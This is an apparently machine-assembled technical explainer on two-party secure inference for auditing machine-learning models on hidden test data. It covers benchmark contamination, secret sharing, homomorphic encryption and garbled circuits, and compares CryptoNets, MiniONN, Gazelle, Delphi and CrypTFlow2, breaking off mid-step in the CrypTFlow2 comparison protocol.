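# Two-party secure inference for AI audits with hidden test data

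## The problem and the cryptographic tools

Two-party secure inference runs a machine-learning model when one party holds the model, another holds the input, and neither will show the other what it has. The two exchange encrypted or random-looking messages, and at the end one or both learn the model's answer. This is a special case of secure multi-party computation. Andrew Yao introduced the two-party form in the 1980s, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended it to larger groups in 1987, according to *Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)* (Lindell, 2020).

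Two-party secure inference can be used in AI audits. An auditor wants to measure how well a model does on a secret set of test items, each an input with its correct answer. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights secret. These are the learned numbers that account for most of the cost of producing the model.

The usual way to test a proprietary model is to send it questions through the owner's API. The owner's servers then hold every question in plain text, and whether those questions end up in training data depends on usage terms, logs and filters that the auditor does not control. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The survey found that 42% of the papers may have leaked test data in this way, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. That figure counts samples that the terms of access allowed OpenAI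 to train on, so it is an upper bound on the number actually used in training.

The auditor could instead ask for the weights and run the test on its own machines. This is easy with an openly published model but rarely happens with a frontier model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has been given unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

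*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem and defines it with sets. The owner wants to keep $P_O$ private and requires $R_O$ from the auditor, while the auditor wants to keep $P_A$ private and requires $R_A$ from the owner. The problem is mutual when $P_O \cap R_A$ and $P_A \cap R_O$ are both non-empty. In an ordinary audit, the weights or the test items always fall in one of these overlaps, because someone must have both to run the model. Cryptography removes that requirement. The auditor then needs only the model's outputs on its items, and the owner doesn't need to read the items.

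The lack of a solution already limits audits. Bucknall and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully secret one. Some test sets also contain material that is dangerous in itself, such as information on cyberattacks, and leaking it does harm even if no one trains a model on it.

### How much a leak distorts the score

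Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition problems. With up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the ceiling. The whole gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

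These models were tiny, with 34 to 344 million parameters, and each setting had one training run, so the threshold of 100 copies probably does not carry over to a frontier system. Prediction error on the test text is a finer measure than the score, and even a single copy lowered it in almost every case. Larger models gained more.

Fine-tuning on leaked items inflates scores with far less repetition. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reanalysed 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test sets. It measured how much better each model did on the original wording of an item than on a paraphrase. This gap was 18.7 percentage points larger for the fine-tuned models than for a clean model. After a single pass over the leaked items, it was 6 points larger.

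In the same study, however, the rankings of 47 public models on the original items and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If all the models have memorised the benchmark to a similar degree, their scores rise together and the ranking stays much the same.

That is reassuring for leaderboards but much less so for audits. An audit normally checks whether one model clears a fixed bar, which depends on its absolute score. Rankings also change when contamination is uneven, as when one owner has seen an auditor's test items and its competitors have not. Xiao and Cheng inserted deliberately contaminated models into a ranking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the switch to paraphrased problems, one of these models fell 10 places and another fell 17.

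Detecting a leak afterwards is also unreliable. The comparison of originals with paraphrases flagged none of the eight models trained on paraphrased test items, and only newly written items exposed them. An auditor that never shows its items to the owner does not need to detect such leaks.

### The ideal audit

If both sides completely trusted a third party, the owner could give that party the weights $w$, and the auditor could give it the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and the correct answers $l_1, \dots, l_t$. The trusted party would run the model on every input, compute what the two sides had agreed on, announce only that result and forget everything else.

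In the simplest case the result is accuracy, which Rajore and colleagues write out item by item. Let $M$ be the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation without the learned numbers. Then $z_i = 1$ if $M(w, x_i) = l_i$ and $z_i = 0$ otherwise, and

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i.$$

For a fairness audit, each item also carries a group label, such as a loan applicant's ethnic group. The trusted party computes a rate for each group and returns the fairness gap, the largest difference between any two groups' rates. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap for error rates and also for the rate at which the model gives a particular decision.

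No such person exists, so cryptographers use the story as a standard for judging real protocols. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) gives the standard definition that a protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve by taking part in it could also be achieved in the ideal world, where the attacker can only choose an input and read an output.

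To prove that a party following the rules learns nothing beyond its own input and output, one builds a simulator. This algorithm receives only that input and output and must produce a fake record of all the messages the party would have received. If no efficient test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, the messages contained nothing the party could not have produced alone. In an audit where the model owner gets no output, the simulator produces a convincing record from the weights alone, so the owner's real record is useless for recovering the test items.

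The definition comes in two strengths, depending on what the attacker may do:

- A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it sees. An example is an owner that enters the right weights, runs the right code, and stores all the traffic in the hope of extracting a test question later.
- A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. An example is an owner that sends a malformed message to see whether the auditor's software stops with an error, because the error depends on a secret bit.

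Segal and colleagues assume a malicious owner and a semi-honest regulator in their fairness audit, since the owner wants the certificate. That seems right for most audits. But the most efficient systems typically assume that everyone is semi-honest, as Rajore and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't protect against a malicious owner, which is the threat an auditor has most reason to worry about.

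### What the ideal party does not protect

Even a perfect imitation of the trusted party has the trusted party's limits, and several of them matter for audits.

The trusted party accepts whatever weights it receives. An owner can therefore submit a model tuned to pass the audit and sell customers a different one, and even a protocol with full malicious security will not detect the substitution.

A malicious party that learns the result first can also stop the protocol before the other party receives it. Two-party protocols usually offer only "security with abort", which permits this. An owner that sees a bad score could therefore abort before the auditor learns it. If only the auditor receives the score, the owner can still abort, but not in response to the score.

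Both parties also inevitably know the computation and the maximum length of the inputs, as *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) notes in describing the ideal world. In an audit, the auditor therefore learns the model's architecture, and the owner learns roughly how many test items there are and how long they can be. Revealing the architecture is a real concession for owners of frontier models, who often treat it as a trade secret.

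The security definition limits what each party can learn from the process of computing the result, but not what they can infer from the result itself. If the auditor submits a single item, the "aggregate" accuracy is 0 or 1 and reveals whether the model answered that item correctly. A score can also reveal information about the hidden items to the model owner.

The choice of output affects the audit's security, and there are two main options. In the first, the auditor receives every prediction and marks the answers itself. The correct answers never enter the protocol, the model owner receives nothing, and the auditor can look at individual mistakes. The auditor also gets one input-output pair per test item, which is about what a paying customer would have.

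In the other, the protocol also takes in the correct answers, marks the model's answers against them and outputs one aggregate score. This reveals far less about the model, but it requires more computation under encryption and doesn't show individual errors. The score can go to the auditor, the owner or both. The trusted party of Segal and colleagues can give each side a different output, and in their audit it sends the owner a certificate once it has verified that the model is fair.

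### The building blocks

Cryptographic protocols calculate with whole numbers, so the parties convert the neural network's fractions to fixed-point numbers by multiplying every value by a power of two and rounding. With 12 binary places, 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 4,096 = 3,072. The product of two such numbers contains the factor 4,096 twice, so the parties have to divide by 4,096 after multiplying, which requires a small protocol of its own when the numbers are hidden. The rounding can also slightly change the model's output.

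Secret sharing splits a number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, one for each party. Suppose the parties calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. The number 37 could become 81 for the auditor and 56 for the owner, since 81 + 56 = 137. Neither share alone reveals anything about 37. To add two shared numbers, each party adds the shares it holds, without communicating with the other.

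Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums contains cross terms that mix the two parties' shares. A trick that Donald Beaver published in 1992 moves most of the work to an earlier time. Before the real inputs exist, the parties prepare shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$. Later, to multiply shared values $x$ and $y$, they reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are random, and use the identity

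$$xy = de + db + ea + c.$$

If $x = 6$, $y = 7$, $a = 10$ and $b = 4$, the parties reveal $d = -4$ and $e = 3$. The right-hand side is then $-12 - 16 + 30 + 40 = 42$, which equals $xy$. Each party computes its share of this sum locally. Each triple can be used only once, so a large model needs a great many.

Preparing the triples is part of the offline phase, the work done before the test item is known. Revealing $d$ and $e$ is part of the online phase, which happens after the auditor supplies the item. Even when a system's reported online phase is fast, someone still has to do the offline work.

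Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertexts without decrypting them. For example, the auditor encrypts 3, the owner multiplies the ciphertext by its weight 5, and the auditor decrypts 15. The auditor could then divide 15 by 3 to learn the weight, so the owner adds a random number to the result before returning it. Partially homomorphic schemes support only some operations, while fully homomorphic ones support enough to compute any function.

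In oblivious transfer, a sender offers several messages and a receiver obtains one of them without the sender learning which. Suppose a toy credit model approves applicants whose income is above a limit. The model's owner offers the messages "refuse" and "approve", and the auditor receives the one that applies to its test applicant without revealing whether the applicant's income is above the limit.

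A garbled circuit is an encrypted logic circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates. For an AND gate, the preparer picks two random keys for each wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts the correct output key under each of the four pairs of input keys and shuffles the four ciphertexts. The evaluator holds one key per input wire, so it can decrypt only one ciphertext, and it gets an output key without knowing whether that key stands for 0 or 1. It receives the keys for the preparer's input bits directly and the keys for its own bits by oblivious transfer. Yao's classic example was a circuit that computes which of two millionaires is richer.

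A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The model owner can append a random number to its weights, use a hash function to turn the result into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint. If the owner later swaps the weights, it can't make the new ones match the published fingerprint.

### Why a neural network splits into two kinds of work

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply incoming numbers by weights and add up the products, and nonlinear layers, which apply a nonlinear function to the results. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

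Linear layers work well with encryption and secret sharing because the owner knows the weights. Suppose a value $x$ enters the layer as shares $x_A$ and $x_O$, and the weight is $w$.

1. The owner multiplies its own share by the weight and gets $w x_O$.
2. The auditor sends an encryption of $x_A$. The owner multiplies it by $w$, subtracts a random number $r$ and sends it back.
3. The auditor decrypts $w x_A - r$, and the owner keeps $w x_O + r$.

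The two results add up to $wx$, so the parties hold shares of the layer's output and can go on to the next layer. This step uses only addition and multiplication by a known number. The attention layers of language models also multiply two values that both depend on the hidden input, which requires triples or a similar technique.

ReLU is different because it depends on whether a number is negative, which neither party can tell from its own share. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, 50 to 99 can stand for −50 to −1. Suppose the auditor holds 81. If the owner holds 56, the number is 37, but if the owner holds 90, it is 71, which stands for −29.

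To find the sign, the parties have to evaluate a logic circuit on the number's bits. In the version Evans and colleagues describe, the protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson computes XOR gates without communication and uses one oblivious transfer for each AND gate. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 32 AND gates, so a layer with 100,000 ReLUs needs more than three million transfers. The number of message rounds also grows with the depth of the circuit. Garbled circuits need only a constant number of rounds, but the party that prepares the circuit has to send an encrypted table for each AND gate.

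A homomorphic encryption scheme that offers only additions and multiplications can't compute ReLU exactly, so designers often replace it with a polynomial, sometimes $x^2$. This matters for an audit because the network with the replacement is a different model from the one on sale. Fully homomorphic schemes that work bit by bit avoid the substitution but are slow. In 2021 Segal and colleagues put their speed at a few hundred AND gates per second at best, and in 2018 Evans and colleagues described them as thousands of times slower than interactive protocols, though with less data to send. Both figures are old, but they explain why many designs use homomorphic encryption or secret sharing for the linear layers and a different tool for the rest.

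### The decisions, in order

An auditor and an owner who want to run such a test must make a series of choices, each of which limits the later ones.

1. They agree on the metric, on whether predictions or only a score may come out, and on who receives it. The owner also decides here whether it can live with disclosing the architecture.
2. They decide what kind of cheating the protocol must withstand, and from which side.
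3. They choose a protocol that fits the model. A small classifier, a deep image network and a language model have very different proportions of linear and nonlinear work.
4. If only a score may come out, they turn the marking scheme into a computation the protocol can run. This is simple for multiple choice and hard for free text.
5. They settle how the owner will show that the weights in the test belong to the model it actually deploys.
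6. They limit how many items and repeat runs the audit may include and how precisely it reports the result, since every published number gives something away.
7. They add up computing time and network traffic for the whole test set, offline phase included, and compare the total with the alternatives, such as a secure enclave (a hardware-isolated environment with encrypted memory) or an intermediary whom both sides are prepared to trust.

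## Small classifiers: CryptoNets, MiniONN and Gazelle

Three systems from 2016 to 2018 showed how to run a small image classifier with these tools. CryptoNets computes the whole network under homomorphic encryption. MiniONN keeps every layer in secret-shared form and uses encryption only to prepare for the run. Gazelle uses encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the nonlinear activation functions between them.

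These systems were designed for a customer who sends an image to a paid prediction service. In an audit, the auditor acts as the customer and the model owner acts as the service. The auditor receives a prediction for each test item and scores it.

The standard tests at the time were MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes such as cars and birds. Both are tiny by current standards, so the timings below are mainly of historical interest. The techniques have lasted better, and Delphi and Cheetah later adapted Gazelle's split for much deeper networks.

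### Computing on an encrypted batch

CryptoNets has the simplest message flow:

1. The auditor encrypts its images with its own key and sends the ciphertexts to the owner.
2. The owner runs the entire network on the ciphertexts without any further contact.
3. The owner returns an encrypted score for each of the ten digits. The auditor decrypts the scores and picks the highest.

The owner sees only ciphertexts, so it can't learn the test items even if it deviates from the protocol, as long as the auditor doesn't reveal what the answers decrypted to. The owner can still return wrong answers.

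The difficulty is in step 2. Each ciphertext contains a small random error, called noise, which is part of what hides the message. Every operation increases the noise, and once it passes a fixed limit, the ciphertext decrypts to the wrong number. Additions increase it slowly, but multiplying two ciphertexts increases it a lot. Multiplicative depth, the largest number of successive multiplications on any path through the calculation, therefore matters most. For example, computing $x^2$ has depth 1, and computing $x^4$ by squaring twice has depth 2.

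CryptoNets uses a levelled scheme, in which the parties choose the maximum depth in advance and make the ciphertexts large enough for it. The amount of computation rises steeply with that depth. According to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), such schemes are practical only for networks of up to three or four layers.

Since such a scheme can't compute ReLU exactly, CryptoNets replaces it with squaring, which uses one level of depth per activation. Its MNIST network has one convolutional layer (explained below) and two fully connected layers, where each output of a layer depends on all of that layer's inputs.

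CryptoNets batches images using a feature called packing. One ciphertext holds thousands of numbers in separate slots, and a single operation acts on all the slots at once. CryptoNets gives each image its own slot, so the first ciphertext holds the first pixel of every image, the second holds the second pixel, and so on.

Suppose the auditor has three images of two pixels each: (3, 5), (7, 1) and (0, 2). The auditor encrypts the first pixels together as (3, 7, 0) and the second pixels as (5, 1, 2), then sends both ciphertexts to the owner. If the owner's weights are 2 and −1, the owner doubles the first ciphertext and subtracts the second, which gives an encryption of (1, 13, −2). Squaring then gives an encryption of (1, 169, 4), whereas ReLU would have given (1, 13, 0).

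*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) reported 99% accuracy and about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. One run takes 297.5 seconds, according to *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018). At 59,000 predictions an hour, that is enough time for about 4,900 predictions, so a run must process thousands of images together. A run with a single image takes just as long, because an operation on a ciphertext takes the same time however many of its slots are in use.

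A customer waiting for one answer would find that delay unacceptable. An auditor usually has all its test items ready at the start and needs only the complete set of answers, so throughput matters far more than the delay for any one image. Batching does not help in an adaptive audit, however, because each question depends on the previous answer.

### Preparing dot products in advance

Liu, Juuti, Lu and Asokan published MiniONN in 2017. It was designed to run an existing network without changing its activations or retraining it.

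Each weighted sum in a linear layer is a dot product. MiniONN does the encrypted part of this calculation on random numbers, before the test item exists. For example, if an item has two pixels, $x = (3, 5)$, and the weights are $w = (2, -1)$, the correct result is $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$. The arithmetic in this example is modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after division by 101.

In the offline phase, the auditor picks random numbers, say $r = (10, 4)$, and sends them encrypted to the owner. The owner computes $w \cdot r = 20 - 4 = 16$ under encryption, subtracts its own random number, say 40, and returns the result. The auditor decrypts it to get $16 - 40 = -24$, which is 77 modulo 101.

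In the online phase, the auditor sends $x - r = (-7, 1)$ without encryption. These numbers look random to the owner, who doesn't know $r$. The owner computes $w \cdot (x - r) + 40 = -15 + 40 = 25$. Now the auditor holds 77 and the owner holds 25. Their sum is 102, which is 1 modulo 101.

The online step therefore needs only ordinary arithmetic. The method is related to Beaver's triples, but adapted to the case where one side knows the weights from the start. Each preparation can be used for only one test item, because reusing $r$ would reveal the difference between two items to the owner.

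For the activation, the two parties feed their shares into a garbled circuit. The circuit adds the shares, applies ReLU and splits the result into new shares for the next layer. Since the circuit computes ReLU itself, the owner can use its existing network once it is converted to fixed-point numbers.

### The masked linear step in Gazelle

Gazelle performs the encrypted linear algebra during the run itself, on the actual data. With the same item and weights, the first layer works as follows:

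1. The auditor encrypts (3, 5) and sends it.
2. The owner computes $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 5 = 1$ under encryption. It then subtracts a random mask, 40, which leaves an encryption of −39, or 62 modulo 101.
3. The auditor decrypts 62, and the owner keeps 40. The two are shares of the result, since 62 + 40 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101.
4. The auditor enters 62 into a garbled circuit. The owner enters 40 and a new random number, say 17. The circuit adds 62 and 40, reduces the sum to 1, applies ReLU and subtracts 17. The auditor receives −16, or 85.
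5. The auditor encrypts 85 and sends it. The owner adds 17 under encryption, which restores the value 1, and starts on the next layer.

The auditor learns nothing about the weights from the 62, because a random mask makes every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. If the weights had been (−2, 1), the result would have been −1, which is 100 modulo 101. The auditor would have received 60, and the circuit would have treated the sum of 100 as negative and replaced it with 0.

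Chen and Fan describe the step with a subtracted mask, as here. Gazelle adds the mask instead, which changes only the signs.

Step 5 also removes the depth problem. The auditor encrypts its share afresh for every layer, so the noise starts again from a low level and builds up over only one linear layer. Within that layer, Gazelle multiplies ciphertexts only by weights the owner knows, not by other ciphertexts. It can therefore use a much simpler and faster scheme than CryptoNets, however many layers the network has.

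However, both parties must stay online and exchange messages at every layer. Gazelle also assumes that both are semi-honest. An auditor can change a value inside the network by secretly adding something to its share between steps 3 and 4, and Chen and Fan used this to extract weights.

### Packing and rotation

A real layer has thousands of values, and encrypting each one separately would be far too slow. Gazelle's ciphertexts have 2,048 slots, each holding a number of about 20 bits. Gazelle fills these slots with values from the same image, so it can answer a single query quickly, whereas CryptoNets fills its slots with values from different images.

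A dot product adds up values from one image. Gazelle puts these values in different slots, but adding ciphertexts only combines values in matching slots. The owner therefore needs rotation, which shifts all the values by some number of slots without decrypting them.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, with weights (2, −1) for the first and (1, 4) for the second. The encrypted input is again (3, 5), so the outputs should be 1 and 3 + 20 = 23.

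The obvious method is to process one row of weights at a time. Multiplying the input (3, 5) by the first row, (2, −1), slot by slot gives (6, −5). The owner rotates this to (−5, 6) and adds the two vectors to get (1, 1), so the first output is 1. The second row needs another multiplication, another rotation and a separate ciphertext. With 1,024 inputs, each row needs ten rotations, each by half as many slots as the one before.

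The diagonal method, which Gazelle takes from earlier work by Halevi and Shoup, arranges the weights so that products that must be added together land in the same slot. In a square table of weights with rows (2, −1) and (1, 4), the main diagonal is (2, 4).

- The owner multiplies (3, 5) by the main diagonal (2, 4) and gets (6, 20).
- It rotates the input to (5, 3), multiplies by the other diagonal (−1, 1) and gets (−5, 3).
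- It adds the two and gets (1, 23), with both outputs in one ciphertext.

Rotations take most of the computing time. Juvekar and colleagues measured 5 microseconds for adding two ciphertexts, 10 for multiplying one by known numbers, and 268 for rotating one. When the owner rotates the same ciphertext many times, it can do most of the work once, and each further rotation then takes about 35 microseconds. The diagonal method benefits because it rotates only the input.

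The diagonal method still needs almost as many rotations as there are inputs, which is wasteful when a layer has many inputs and few outputs. Gazelle's hybrid method uses diagonals that wrap around the short side of the table of weights. This leaves each output split into several partial sums in different slots, which are added together using a few more rotations. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, the row-by-row method took 1,280 rotations and 880 milliseconds, the diagonal method 1,023 rotations and 192 milliseconds, and the hybrid method 67 rotations and 16 milliseconds.

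Convolutional layers use the same operations. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. With a 3 × 3 filter, each output pixel depends on nine input pixels. The owner makes eight rotated copies of the encrypted image, each of which moves a different neighbour into the pixel's slot. The owner then multiplies the original and each copy by the matching filter weight and adds up the nine results. At the edges of the image, a rotation brings in pixels that aren't neighbours, so the owner sets the weights in those slots to zero.

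All this work goes into the linear layers because they contain the multiplications. The layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs has 131,072 multiplications but only 128 activations. A garbled circuit requires sending data for every AND gate, so it is practical for the activations but needs far too much communication for the multiplications.

### What the owner reveals

The model owner masks the numbers that the auditor decrypts, but the noise in a returned ciphertext also depends on the weights, and the auditor can see that noise with its decryption key. One remedy is to hide the noise by adding a much larger random error, which requires larger ciphertexts. Gazelle instead finishes the decryption inside a garbled circuit, so the auditor never sees the noise.

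Gazelle also limits what the auditor learns about the architecture to the number of layers and the number of values in each. It hides the size of the filters, which MiniONN reveals, as well as how far the filters move at each step and which layers are convolutional. The model's owner can disguise the layer sizes too by adding dummy operations, with a proportional increase in overhead.

Juvekar and colleagues note that a customer could still train an imitation of the network on its predictions, and they suggest limiting the number of queries. They consider such a limit practical when the customer wants to test a network before buying it, which is close to what an auditor does.

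### Times and traffic

The following figures all come from the comparison by Juvekar and colleagues. They are for one image, but the CryptoNets figures are the same for a full batch. CryptoNets has no separate offline phase in this comparison.

| Network | System | Offline time (s) | Online time (s) | Total traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squaring | CryptoNets | – | 297.5 | 372.2 |
| MNIST, squaring | MiniONN | 0.88 | 0.40 | 47.6 |
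| MNIST, squaring | Gazelle | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, ReLU | MiniONN | 3.58 | 5.74 | 657.5 |
| MNIST, ReLU | Gazelle | 0.48 | 0.33 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | MiniONN | 472 | 72 | 9,272 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | Gazelle | 9.34 | 3.56 | 1,236 |

MiniONN's 47.6 MB is the sum of its offline and online traffic. The original table prints that total against a neighbouring network by mistake.

Gazelle ran on two Amazon c4.xlarge servers in the same data-centre zone, each with four processor threads and 7.5 GB of memory. The times for the other systems probably come from different machines, so the time ratios are rough. Traffic is a safer comparison because it depends much less on the hardware.

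The paper's introduction reports 3.6 seconds for Gazelle and 72 for MiniONN on CIFAR-10 as end-to-end latency, but these times cover only the online phase. With the offline phase, the totals are 12.9 and 544 seconds. An auditor should use these totals because the parties have to repeat the offline work for every test item, except that Gazelle encodes the owner's weights for encrypted multiplication only once per network.

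Accuracy is harder to compare. CryptoNets is 99% accurate on MNIST, but Juvekar and colleagues, who take their network layouts from earlier papers, report no accuracy for Gazelle on either dataset. In principle Gazelle computes the same function as the original network, but its numbers have only about 20 bits, and Juvekar and colleagues don't test whether the rounding changes any predictions. Auditors would have to check this separately, for example by having the owner run the fixed-point and original versions on the same public images.

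### Which design suits thousands of items

Gazelle is about 10,000 times faster than CryptoNets on a single image with the same squaring network, but only about twice as fast on an audit of 10,000 images. The gap shrinks because CryptoNets processes thousands of images in each run. Gazelle would take 5 minutes at 0.03 seconds per image, and CryptoNets would take about 10 minutes at 59,000 predictions an hour. CryptoNets would send less data, roughly 1 GB over three runs compared with Gazelle's 5 GB.

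CryptoNets, the oldest of the three designs, is still a sensible choice for a large fixed test set when the network is shallow and uses squaring as its activation function. It also requires the least coordination, since the auditor sends one batch of ciphertexts and waits for the results.

Hardly any deployed classifier looks like that, though. For an ordinary network with ReLU, Gazelle is the best of the three. Processing 10,000 images one after another with Gazelle takes a little over two hours on the MNIST network and about 36 hours on the CIFAR-10 network. MiniONN would take 26 hours and 63 days, respectively.

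Adding machines can shorten the computing time, but it doesn't reduce the traffic. Classifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with Gazelle requires transferring about 12.4 TB, which would take two organisations more than 11 days over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The delay for each message matters less, because the parties can process many images in parallel and send their messages together.

Gazelle can also pack several images into one ciphertext, as CryptoNets does, which increases throughput but also delay. Juvekar and colleagues suggest this for convolutions but don't time it on a full network, and the version they describe reveals the filter size.

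*NASS* (2020) called Gazelle's 13 seconds an image "obviously still unsatisfactory" and used an automated search to find network architectures better suited to the protocol. That is reasonable for a company designing a new private service, but an auditor has to test the model that already exists.

### When the model changes to suit the encryption

ReLU activations require so much traffic that it is tempting to change the model. In Gazelle's measurements, 10,000 ReLUs require 71 MB, or about 7 kB each. Squaring instead requires about 45 bytes per value, some 150 times less.

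But squaring is a very different function. ReLU turns −2 into 0 and leaves 13 unchanged, whereas squaring turns them into 4 and 169. An owner can't swap one for the other in a trained network, because the later layers were trained on ReLU's outputs. The owner has to retrain the network, and the audit then measures the retrained model.

The score could be too low or too high. Juvekar and colleagues warn that the change may reduce accuracy, in which case a good product could fail the audit. The retrained model could also do better than the deployed one on whatever the audit measures, particularly if the owner tunes it for the audit.

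Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in fairness. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, 500 of which concern a minority group, and the deployed model and its replacement each make 100 mistakes, so both are 99% accurate. If the replacement makes 5 of its mistakes on the minority group, its error rate is 1% for both groups and the fairness gap is zero. If the deployed model makes 50 of its mistakes there, its error rate is 10% for the minority group and about 0.5% for everyone else. An audit of the replacement would then clear a product with a gap of more than nine percentage points.

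An owner could show that the deployed and modified models agree on public data, but that is weak evidence that they agree on the hidden items, which the auditor wrote because public data wasn't enough. If the audit is to support a claim about a deployed product, the parties should either accept the overhead of using the real activations or require the owner to deploy the modified model.

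## Deep image classifiers: Delphi, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah

Gazelle needs 13 seconds and 1.2 GB of traffic to classify one 32 × 32 image. Practical image classifiers are much larger. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Networks typically receive each photograph as a 224 × 224 colour image. A common choice of network is ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

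Three protocols published between 2020 and 2022 brought secure inference to networks of this size. Delphi moves the homomorphic encryption to the offline phase, CrypTFlow2 replaces the garbled circuits with a more efficient way of comparing numbers, and Cheetah removes the rotations from the encrypted linear layers. All three assume semi-honest parties. Later designs such as *Fusion* (2022) also protect against a malicious model owner.

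### Moving the encryption offline

The owner knows its weights long before the auditor supplies a test item, and the auditor can choose its random masks just as early. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) therefore does all the encrypted work in advance. MiniONN prepared its dot products in a similar way, but Delphi uses Gazelle's much faster encrypted linear algebra.

Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$ and $x_i$ the layer's input. For each layer, the auditor picks a random mask $r_i$ and the owner picks a random mask $s_i$. The offline phase has two steps:

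1. The auditor sends an encryption of $r_i$. The owner computes $W_i r_i - s_i$ under encryption and returns it, and the auditor decrypts it.
2. The owner prepares a garbled circuit for the layer's ReLUs and sends it. The auditor obtains the keys for its own inputs to the circuit by oblivious transfer.

The online phase starts when the auditor sends the masked test item $x_1 - r_1$. For each layer, the owner computes $W_i(x_i - r_i) + s_i$ with ordinary arithmetic, which can run on a graphics processor, and sends the auditor the circuit keys for the result. The auditor evaluates the circuit and returns its output to the owner. The shares change as follows, where the first row is the starting point given in *SECO* (2024), which builds on Delphi.

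| Stage | Auditor holds | Owner holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | $r_i$ | $x_i - r_i$ |
| After the weights | $W_i r_i - s_i$ | $W_i(x_i - r_i) + s_i$ |
| After ReLU | $r_{i+1}$ | $\text{ReLU}(W_i x_i) - r_{i+1}$ |

For example, take a layer with one input, 7, and one weight, 3, and let the masks be $r = 20$ and $s = 50$. The auditor gets 3 × 20 − 50 = 10 offline. Online, the owner holds 7 − 20 = −13 and computes 3 × (−13) + 50 = 11. The two shares add to 21, which is 3 × 7. If the auditor's mask for the next layer is 30, the circuit gives the owner 21 − 30 = −9.

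Delphi's best-known result is a 22-fold improvement in online prediction latency over earlier work. Mishra and colleagues specify "online" in the version on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, but the abstract on the conference website has only "prediction latency". As with MiniONN, the parties still have to repeat the offline work for every item.

The total time therefore falls much less than the online time. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) reports timings for Delphi on ResNet32, a smaller network for 32 × 32 images. Only 7 of the 69 seconds per image are online. The ReLUs, for which the parties prepare and transfer more than 5 GiB of garbled circuits and related messages, take 53 seconds.

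Delphi's planner tries to reduce this by searching for versions of the network in which polynomials replace some of the ReLUs. The operator can then choose between speed and accuracy. Low-degree polynomials need only a few multiplications, which the parties can do with Beaver triples. But the planner produces a different network, so an auditor testing an existing product has to leave the planner off and compute every ReLU with the secure protocol. The ResNet32 timings above are for the network with all its ReLUs.

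### Comparing numbers by oblivious transfer

CrypTFlow2 makes the ReLUs themselves more efficient. To apply ReLU to a shared number, the parties must find its sign, and CrypTFlow2 reduces this to comparing a number the owner knows with one the auditor knows.

With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic is modulo 256 and the top bit is 1 for negative numbers. Suppose the owner's share is 100 and the auditor's is 161. They add up to 261, which is 5 modulo 256, so the hidden number is 5. In binary the shares are 0 1100100 and 1 0100001. The top bit of the sum is the XOR of the two top bits and the carry from the lower seven bits. The lower seven bits are 100 and 33 in decimal, which add up to 133. That is more than 127, so the carry is 1. The XOR of 0, 1 and 1 is 0, so the hidden number isn't negative.

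The owner and the auditor need to cooperate only to compute the carry, which is 1 exactly when 127 − 100 = 27 is less than 33. The owner can work out 27 and the auditor knows 33, so comparing them is Yao's millionaires' problem.

CrypTFlow2 compares the two numbers by cutting each into blocks. With two blocks each, the number with the smaller upper block is the smaller number, and the lower blocks matter only when the upper ones are equal. Suppose the auditor has 33 and the other party has 27. With a lower block of four bits, 27 splits into 1 and 11, and 33 into 2 and 1, so 27 is smaller because 1 is less than 2. If the auditor had 23 instead, which splits into 1 and 7, the upper blocks would be equal, and 27 would not be smaller because 11 is not less than 7.

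The parties compare each block with one oblivious transfer:

1. The owner writes a message for each of the 16 values the auditor's block could have. The message contains two bits: whether the owner's block is smaller than that value, and whether it is equal.
2. The owner flips these bits according to two random bits that it keeps.
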